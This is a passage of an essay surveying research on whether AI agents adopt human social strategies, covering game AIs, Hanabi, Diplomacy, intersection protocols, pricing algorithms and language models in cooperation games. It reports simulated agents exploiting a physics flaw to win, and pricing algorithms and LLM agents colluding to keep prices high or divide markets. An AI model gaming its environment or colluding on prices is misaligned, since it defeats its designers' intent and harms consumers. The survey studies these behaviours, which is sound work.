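In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the weakness. Using a bishop to provoke a pawn is an old trick, but the quiet queen sacrifice it prepared was new.

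Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero gave less importance to material than human players do and more to space and active pieces, and switched readily between the two sides of the board. They suggest several reasons. Human players learn rules of thumb early, such as getting the king to safety, and these affect which moves they notice. Human players also get tired, so when they are winning they try to finish quickly and avoid complications, whereas AlphaZero had no reason to hurry.

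They also think people play differently because their opponents are people. A grandmaster in a drawn position may choose a slightly inferior move that makes the game confusing, hoping for a mistake. AlphaZero trained against an equally strong opponent, so it looked for the best move against perfect play. Suppose the sound move always draws, while a tricky one wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, the tricky move is better when the opponent errs more than half the time. Each approach suits the expected opponent. This is the closest thing to a social strategy in these studies, and it suggests that some human methods would become useless among machines simply because the other players would lack human weaknesses.

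### How each side can read the games

Someone who shares Barnett's view can point out that AlphaZero had no human teacher, no human body and no ties to human traditions, yet its evaluations of rooks, kings and pawns came to resemble people's. Human players' evaluations apparently reflect the game itself rather than human peculiarities. The result also gives some support to Pope's expectation that different learners will end up with similar representations.

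Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that AlphaGo Zero arrived at human Go knowledge without any human motive, and that it beat people because of what it did differently. If the knowledge it shared with human players had been enough, it wouldn't have needed new corner sequences. They could add that a chess program that values a rook as people do may still sacrifice its queen in positions where people would never consider it.

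These readings mostly concern different levels of detail. Machines and human players agree most on the basic quantities that anyone who wants to win must track, such as how many pieces are left. They agree less on how to trade one quantity against another, and least on specific sequences of moves. If social life is similar, machines would very likely track who owes what to whom, but human ideas about when to forgive a debt would be a much less reliable guide to how machines behave.

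### Antennas, algorithms and hide-and-seek

Search has also produced odd-looking solutions outside games. In 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, carrying antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. Each candidate was a list of instructions for shaping a wire, such as how far to extend it and where to bend. The program simulated how well each antenna would work, kept the best and altered their instructions to make new candidates. The resulting antenna looked like a mangled paperclip, whereas the conventional design for the mission was a neat coil of four wires. When mission planners changed the satellites' orbit, the engineers adjusted the scoring and had a new design within weeks.

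The program could choose the antenna's shape but not its frequency, because ground stations had to receive the signal. Even in this highly technical problem, one part of the solution depended on what another party expected.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve discovered, among other things, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 grids.

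DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. As in Go, much of this was rediscovery and some was new. But AlphaEvolve's language model had learned from human writing, so its rediscoveries are less impressive than AlphaGo Zero's. Later systems such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve also combine a language model's suggestions with automatic scoring.

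AlphaEvolve also discovered a rule for assigning jobs to computers. Google used it in its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google chose this rule over one from reinforcement learning partly because its engineers could read the rule and predict what it would do.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when all of them were out of sight, and seekers scored when any hider was visible. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then exploited a flaw in the simulator that let an agent move a box while standing on it. They "surfed" across the room on boxes and looked over the walls. The hiders responded by locking all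 the boxes as well.

Children would probably have called the surfing cheating and agreed to ban it. The agents couldn't propose a rule, and their score didn't reward keeping one, so each side changed the physical situation until the other's trick stopped working. Teammates did cooperate, sometimes by passing boxes to each other, but they shared a single score and had no reason to bargain. In this small case, optimisation produced another way to do what a norm might have done. But the agents had no way to complain, so the result doesn't show whether they would have preferred locks to an agreement if both had been possible.

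### An intersection without traffic lights

Traffic is a more clearly social problem, since drivers have different destinations and each would like to go first. Traffic lights solve it by letting whole streams of cars through in turn. This suits people, who can recognise a red light but couldn't safely time a crossing to a fraction of a second. In 2008 the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone published a design for an intersection that coordinates driverless cars without lights.

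*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes an intersection where a program called the intersection manager controls the crossing and each car has its own program, the driver agent. An approaching car asks the manager to reserve the parts of the intersection it will need for the times it will need them. The manager simulates the car's path and compares it with the reservations it has already confirmed. If there is no conflict, the car gets its reservation and tries to arrive as planned. Otherwise, it has to ask again later.

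Suppose a northbound car has reserved the centre of the crossing from 10.0 to 10.8 seconds, and an eastbound car requests the same spot from 10.5 to 11.3. The manager rejects the request. The eastbound car slows slightly and requests 10.8 to 11.6 instead, which is free, so it loses 0.3 seconds. With a traffic light that was red for 30 seconds of every minute, half the cars would arrive on red and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average delay over all cars would be 7.5 seconds, plus the time spent queuing and getting back up to speed.

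These numbers are invented, but simulations support the same conclusion. Dresner and Stone found that reservations drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights, provided that traffic was balanced and every vehicle was autonomous. The second condition is demanding, because even one human driver who can't reserve a slot needs some other signal. Dresner and Stone also described a version that keeps the lights for such drivers while letting driverless cars through on red when the way is clear.

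The protocol details in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) look surprisingly familiar. When two cars want the same slot, the one that asked first gets it, as in any queue. A car that makes a new request loses its earlier reservation, so it can't hoard slots. After refusing a car, the manager records how far away it was and limits how far away the next successful request may come from. This stops a car further back from reserving a slot it couldn't use because the refused car is still in front of it.

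A reservation is a kind of property right, though it covers a few square metres and lasts less than a second. It excludes others, and a central authority records reservations and settles disputes. The system has no traffic lights, and drivers no longer glance or wave at each other, but it still relies on queuing, property and a central authority. The example shows that machines can use such ideas in a form too fast and precise for people. But people designed the system and presumably borrowed these ideas from arrangements they knew, so it isn't evidence that machines would have invented them.

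People also disagree about who ought to go first. Serving the earliest request is simple and needs very little information, but it ignores urgency, so a car going to a shop goes ahead of one carrying someone to hospital if it asks a moment sooner. Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski extended Dresner and Stone's model in 2012, and researchers have since examined the ethics and law of a version in which cars bid for their slots. Bidding lets the urgent car go first if its passenger can pay, but it also lets a rich shopper go ahead of a poor patient. Simulating delays cannot determine whether that is acceptable.

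### Scores, rules and consent

Human chess players had centuries to improve their openings, and a bad idea could lose games within hours. Institutions get much slower and less reliable feedback. If a country changes its bankruptcy law, it may take twenty years to learn whether the change helped, and by then many other things will have changed too. This gives some reason to think that human institutions are further from the best possible ones than human chess was, and so leave machines more room for improvement. But a machine would get the same poor feedback. It couldn't improve bankruptcy law through millions of rounds of self-play unless it had a simulation of creditors and debtors that it could trust. Even small errors in the simulation could mislead it, because a search can exploit them, as the box-surfing seekers did in the hide-and-seek experiment.

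In Go and chess the rules also stay the same while the players improve. Creditors who discovered a loophole in a simulated bankruptcy law could exploit it for as long as the simulation ran, but in a real country the debtors would press for a new law, so a solution that depends on fixed rules would be much less useful.

The main difference between the games and institutions is that an institution works only if the other participants use it too. AlphaGo didn't need Lee Sedol to accept move 37, and a method of multiplication is correct whatever anyone thinks of it. But a driverless car gains nothing by sending reservation requests to an ordinary traffic light, however good the protocol is. Chess players also have directly opposed aims, so AlphaZero never had to work out which of several good arrangements a partner expected. Two of its training runs could prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez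 without either playing worse, but two cars with different rules about who goes first could collide.

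## What machines do when success depends on shared conventions

A chess program can largely ignore who its opponent is, because in a balanced game of pure conflict an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, and the opponent's mistakes usually help. Players who depend on each other have no such guarantee. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program moves right because that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it moves left because a sensible partner would then secure 8 points for them both, but the partner chooses badly and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

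Partners can also fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine two strangers who each choose one of ten levers without talking, and who earn 1 point only if they choose the same one. The levers are interchangeable, so strangers who choose at random match one time in ten. If matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9 points, strangers who choose at random among the other nine get about 0.11 points on average, but they get 0.9 if both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only distinctive one.

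A self-play program will never settle on the lever worth 0.9 points, because it and its copy can both choose one worth 1 point. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, self-play programs got the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with programs from other training runs.

### Private signals in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi poses the same problem on a larger scale. Players work as a team, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. They take turns playing a card, discarding one, or using up a hint to tell a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. The team builds one stack for each of the five colours, in numerical order. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game.

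A hint can mean more than its literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two players who use "blue" to tell a partner to play her leftmost card. Such a code works very well between players who share it but is useless or harmful with anyone else. Hu and colleagues measured the difference by training 12 agents with each of several methods, then pairing agents from separate runs.

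| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with shuffled colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Ordinary self-play produced agents that played almost perfectly with their own teammates but could hardly play with anyone else. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

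Hu and colleagues call the colour-shuffling method other-play. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so the program can give each player a different random relabelling of them in every training game. A code that depends on blue then stops working, because one player's blue may be the other's red. Cards must be played in numerical order, so relabelling the numbers would change the game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way tend to hint a card's number to show that it is playable, and the partner will often play it without knowing its colour. Like the 0.9 lever, this signal uses a difference in the game itself, so agents trained separately can find it. But shuffling doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are relabelled.

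In the same study, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent in this trial was a better model that scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same design. So agents of one design can coordinate fairly well with each other and still be bad partners for people.

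Human conventions often depend on labels that Hu and colleagues deliberately left out. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark because they know the same things about the city. Machines without that shared knowledge would have no reason to choose the same place.

### People and programs in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested how machines work with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, as many times as they can. The kitchens are cramped or awkwardly divided, so the cooks have to share the work and avoid blocking each other.

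Researchers trained one set of agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They trained another set with a simple model of human play, a network trained to imitate recorded games between people. They then paired both sets with a second human model, built from different recordings. The agents that had trained only with other agents did far worse with it than with agents like themselves. The human model's poor play couldn't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained with that second model scored much higher.

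The researchers also recruited 60 people to play with the agents. The agent trained on human behaviour did better than its rivals in three kitchen layouts and about as well as the best of them in two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it went round in only one direction and collided with people until they gave way.

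Those collisions suggest that machine conventions could spread regardless of merit. Going clockwise is no better than going anticlockwise, but the person yielded because the agent had finished training and couldn't change its behavior.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their agent had benefited from training with a more varied partner rather than from learning about humans in particular. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety can help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on a deliberately wide range of conventions played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner. But variety didn't help when a person wanted something different from what the training partners did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming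 Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with many partners, all of them good at making onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. More recent systems, such as the one in *CooT* (2025), try to adapt to a new partner during play.

### Diplomacy for two and for seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Players reveal their orders at the same time. Attacks usually need support from another unit, which may belong to another player, so players need temporary allies to make much progress. Researchers often use a version in which players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

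Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, scoring 87 percent of the points over 26 games, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. This version keeps the full game's board, pieces and most of its rules, but neither player has allies.

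The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game. To compare two programs, they placed one copy of one among six copies of the other. If the programs were equally good, each copy would average one seventh of the points, about 14.3 percent. SearchBot was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| One player | Six others | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
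| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| Program with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average when it joined a group of players with human habits, but a player with human habits was nearly helpless among copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the way allies coordinate attacks. Once two allies agree on a target, one unit must attack while the other supports it, and their orders must match exactly. Either assignment of these roles can be stable, but a player who expects the opposite one will be a useless ally. DORA also did poorly against another run of itself, which supports this explanation because the two runs learned by the same method and differed mainly in their random starting point.

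The program with a human start learned from human games before self-play. For its most successful version, the researchers stopped training early and never let it change which moves it considered in training games. This version did far better among SearchBots than DORA did, so it had improved on human play while staying compatible with it. That fits the view that machines would copy human strategies first and redesign them later, but the researchers had to limit the program's training to get this result.

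### How far to depart from human play

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, made that restraint part of the method. Their program, Diplodocus, starts from a network that estimates how often people would choose each action in a given position. When it plans, it tries to score well but pays a penalty for straying from those frequencies. A number called λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. As the planning calculation settles, the result approaches a simple rule:

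probability of an action ∝ human frequency × exp(value/λ)

The value is the score the program expects from the action, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. When λ is large, value/λ is close to zero for every action, so the program plays roughly as people do. When λ is small, even slight differences in value outweigh human habit.

Suppose people follow a certain convention 99 percent of the time and its value is 1, while a rival practice has a frequency of 1 percent and a value of 2. The rival's weight relative to the convention's is

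(0.01 × *e*^(2/λ)) / (0.99 × *e*^(1/λ)) = *e*^(1/λ)/99.

At λ = 1 this ratio is 2.718/99, or about 0.027, so the program chooses the rival about 3 percent of the time. At λ = 0.1 it is about 222, and the program chooses the rival more than 99 percent of the time. The two are equally likely when *e*^(1/λ) = 99, or λ is about 0.22. The change is sudden, and it happens at a lower λ when fewer people would choose the rival. If only one person in ten thousand would, as DeepMind estimated for AlphaGo's move 37, λ would have to fall below about 0.11. An action that people never took would have a probability of zero at any λ.

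So far the rival's value of 2 has been fixed, as it would be in chess. Suppose instead that the convention is worth 1 if the partner also follows it, the rival is worth 2 if the partner also uses it, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If the partner follows the convention 99 percent of the time, the convention has an expected value of 0.99 and the rival 0.02. At λ = 0.1, the program now chooses the rival less than once in a million times. Putting more weight on results makes the program more likely to stick to the old convention, although everybody would be better off with the new one.

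The rival convention becomes the better choice when 2*q* > 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that a partner uses it, so *q* must be above one third. A machine that mostly deals with people would therefore keep to human practice, while one that mostly deals with other machines might switch once enough of them had. A machine that could tell which kind of partner it faced could follow one convention with people and another with machines.

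Diplodocus plays better when it assumes that other players follow human habits more closely than it does. During planning it models every player with a mixture of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but it chooses its own moves at 0.0001. λ has to be small because scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1. An advantage of 0.01 over another action raises an action's relative probability by only about 10 percent at λ = 0.1, but overwhelmingly at 0.0001. On the first turn the program uses λ = 0.01 to keep its openings closer to those people play.

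Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one program and six people, and 62 people took part. The two versions had average scores of 27 and 26 percent, compared with 23 percent for a program trained to exploit an exact imitation of human play and 13 percent for DORA. The margins of error, about 4 points for each program, are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with.

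### Learners that arrived at tit-for-tat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some learners have reached a familiar human strategy without any human examples. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) began with ordinary learners, each of which adjusts its strategy to score better against the other's current one. These usually learned to defect. Early in training, a learner's choices hardly depend on what its partner did before, so the partner can defect with little retaliation. In the dealers' game from the first section, if the grain dealer sends his cart half the time whatever happens, the cloth dealer averages 3 by cheating and 1.5 by sending hers.

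The researchers' method, LOLA, has each learner take account of how the other is about to learn. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two strategies, and *V*₁ for the first learner's expected long-run score. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step the second learner will take to improve its own score. That step depends on θ₁, so the first learner can influence it.

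If the cloth dealer becomes more likely to answer cheating with cheating, she may gain little at once, but she changes what the grain dealer learns. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. A single cheat gains him 2 now and, if she is sure to retaliate once, loses him 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in the next round. If she retaliates only half the time, he loses 1.35 on average and still comes out ahead by cheating. A LOLA learner can therefore benefit from making its retaliation reliable, because its partner will then learn to be honest.

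Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA learners mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat, in which a player responds to each instance of cheating by cheating back. They also found that a learner gains by switching from the ordinary learning rule to LOLA. A later paper, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), describes the result the same way.

This is evidence for convergence, since the training didn't favour reciprocity for its own sake and used no human games. But tit-for-tat isn't hard to find in such a small game, where each player has two moves and a strategy that remembers one round has only four outcomes to respond to. The researchers also built in the crucial step of anticipating how the partner would learn. Barnett could say that the problem led self-interested learners to a human strategy. Yudkowsky could point out that they reached it by calculating a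 partner's next adjustment, with nothing like resentment or gratitude.

### High prices and the missing punishment

For several years the best-known example of machines converging on a human social strategy was price collusion. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported that simple pricing algorithms had learned to collude in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each firm used Q-learning, keeping a table of how profitable each price had been after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. It updated the table after every round and experimented less over time. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate and they couldn't communicate, but their prices settled well above the competitive level.

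The economists then forced one firm to cut its price for one round. Its rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. This pattern looked like the temporary punishment that holds a human cartel together.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. The pairs' prices averaged about 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.93. When one member of a pair was forced to cut its price, its rival nearly always lowered its own, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their old pattern. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts.

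Further tests, with learning switched off, fit that theory badly. When the researchers forced a firm to *raise* its price, the rival usually responded with the same drop and recovery, as Epivent and Lambin had also found. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible combination, so they would have recovered after any disturbance. The algorithms also did badly against an opponent that kept its price high until somebody undercut it, then punished them by pricing competitively forever. Of the 2,048 algorithms, 77 percent undercut it within four rounds and never went back to cooperating. The researchers wrote two punishment strategies by hand, which showed that the table was large enough to hold one, but training hadn't produced any.

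The researchers also calculated the best possible reply to each partner's fixed strategy, which earned 17.5 percent more on average than the algorithm's own play. So these pairs weren't in equilibrium, and a firm that knew its rival's table could have profited by leaving the arrangement. The algorithms had stopped experimenting before finding these better replies. In five pairs trained with a method closer to that of Calvano's team, the possible gain was 10.4 percent.

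When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different runs, 80 percent of the price rise above the competitive level disappeared. Calvano's team had seen a similar drop, which partly reversed as the algorithms kept learning together. As with the Maghribi traders, the result was easier to observe than the mechanism behind it. The pricing algorithms' cooperation was specific to the partner, like that of the Hanabi agents.

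The audit covers one simple kind of algorithm in one simulated market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned collusive prices that were best responses to each other, which would be a proper equilibrium, and did so much faster. High prices may also not require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that they can arise because deploying an algorithm commits the firm in advance to how it will respond.

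It is hard to tell how much of this happens in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study in which pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one petrol station. If the software had only judged demand better, a station without competitors should have seen its margins rise too. This suggests the software weakened competition, though margins alone can't show whether it did so by punishing price cuts.

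### Language models that set prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning algorithms often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model, by contrast, can start setting prices from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between themselves, another familiar practice of human cartels.

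These arrangements can be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairs of similar, patient agents keep prices high, but differences between them weaken the effect. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, prices fell almost to the cost of production, below what self-interested competitors would charge. Agents that were only maximising profit would have stopped at the competitive price, so these agents seem to have been following the instruction.

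It is still uncertain whether language models punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues found that worries about price wars contributed to the high prices, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that their evidence came from correlations between rivals' prices, from what the agents wrote, and from restarting agents with altered plans. A cartel in the strict sense requires that undercutting would provoke a costly response, and the paper sets out to test whether training by reward teaches agents to punish undercutting or only to charge high prices. Even if language models do punish price cuts, that would be weaker evidence of independent discovery than LOLA's tit-for-tat, because the models could have learned about price wars from their training text.

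## Whether learning from human text keeps machines to human ways

A language model that punishes a price cut may do so because it has inferred that punishment is profitable, or because its training text described price wars. The same uncertainty applies to almost all of these models' social behavior, since they learn first from human writing and then from reward. A language model starts its later training with human habits, as did Diplodocus, a Diplomacy program that was penalized for departing from human play. Developers of language models need not impose such a penalty.

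Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's humanlike manner is misleading. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that AI already seems to work very differently from people, and that this is harder to see when it is using its intelligence to imitate them. To predict the next line of a quarrel, a model needs to know what an angry person would write, but it needn't be angry. On the opposing view, a model uses the strategies it imitates. If it writes a threat while negotiating for a customer, it is using the threat to negotiate, and the other side has to respond whatever process produced it.

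Both views could be true of present models, but they lead to different expectations about models that have had much more reward training or that deal mostly with other machines. If human conduct is only superficial, these models should lose it wherever it no longer helps them.

### How later training moves models away from people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how much probability various language models gave to each person's response. If seven participants in ten press a certain key, a model that gives that key a 70 percent chance scores better than one that gives it a 100 percent chance. Base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, nearly always predicted people's responses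 better than versions of the same models that developers had trained further.

The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But across four generations of Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Whether further training has this effect depends on what it rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had trained on human responses from an earlier collection, and it predicted people better than it had before that training, even on new tasks.

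The gap was largest in tasks about language and reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about social life. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It compares how well 120 base models and their further-trained counterparts predict more than 10,000 decisions that people made while bargaining, persuading, negotiating and playing repeated games. The base models predicted better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as their counterparts did. The further-trained models did better in settings where people were more likely to do what theory prescribes.

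That reversal matters because human text contains advice as well as examples. A model can learn from it both how people behave in a prisoner's dilemma and how game theorists say they should behave. A model that becomes less like an ordinary person may therefore be following textbook advice that people wrote.

### Conventions and shared fisheries

Some human-like results hardly depend on human text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a naming game among 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

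Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and with three of them the whole group had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. When agents running one of the models chose between two letters, they repeated their choice 99.4 percent of the time after a first success and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a first failure. A simple mathematical model of agents who remember past plays follows much the same path to consensus, though it isn't trained on any text. The emergence of a convention is therefore good evidence of convergence but weak evidence that the agents were imitating people.

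When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. Even when individual agents had shown no initial preference, some letters won more often than others, because small asymmetries in how agents responded to their early successes and failures built up. A committed minority could overturn an established convention, but it had to be larger when the group's existing letter was one of these favourites. A population of machines might therefore keep or drop a human convention for reasons unrelated to its merits.

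Matching letters is easy because the agents have no conflict of interest. An earlier study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a wide range of two-player games. The models did well in games that rewarded self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that required coordination.

Sharing a limited resource combines both difficulties. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents running on the same model share a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the agents harvest every month and the remainder grows back, so there is a largest total harvest they can repeat indefinitely. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's harvest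 doubles up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the 50 that are left grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the fish run out in the third.

Only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of harvesting. These agents managed the fishery badly rather than finding a non-human way to manage it. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from later experiments that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail even when they would lose nothing by coordinating.

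In a successor to GovSim, agents can propose rules for the fishery and vote on them, and the software then carries them out. According to *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), this raised the chance that all five agents would survive by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant. It gave no such advantage when the lake couldn't feed everyone. The agents evidently benefited from a human institution, but the researchers had supplied the system of proposing and voting, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have invented it themselves.

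### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

In a public goods game, players decide whether to put their points into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all of them. Say four players have 100 points each and the pot doubles. A player who contributes all 100 adds 200 to the pot but gets back only 50 of those, losing 50. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

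In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models on this game and the prisoner's dilemma. One model in each pair answered directly and the other reasoned at length first. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

| Models (direct / reasoning) | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
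| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself work through the public goods game in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 percent. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. Nobody had told it to be selfish, but it seems to have treated a request for careful analysis as a request for the self-interested choice that standard economic theory predicts.

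In a single round, that answer is correct for a player who wants only points, but it is less clearly right when the game continues. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Li and Shirado had told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, which may have made the one-round answer seem more suitable than it was.

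Players can also sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and its target 3. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, people had contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length, contributed 18.7, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation, since o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest.

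Llama matched people's contributions but relied almost entirely on rewards, even though it had learned from human text. Its ratio of punishment to reward was 0.06, compared with 1.66 for people. Training as an agreeable assistant may explain this, though the experiment didn't test that. Not all language models are reluctant to punish. When Li and Shirado showed models a player who had treated someone else selfishly, GPT-4o paid to punish that player in 98 of 100 trials, and o1, which reasoned more, did so in 59. These models often bore that cost to uphold a norm, which Byrnes had doubted AIs would do.

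### What newer models do

More recent reasoning models look more cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated in 57 percent of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54 percent and Gemini 3 in 52 percent. Cooperation depended strongly on the partner. Across the three models, it was 91 percent with partners programmed to be generous and 18 percent with partners programmed to exploit them. The models also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation.

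People respond in the same directions, but the models' explanations suggest that they learned these responses partly as theory. All three named tit-for-tat. LOLA's learners arrived at that strategy without human examples, whereas these models could have learned it from any account of Axelrod's work.

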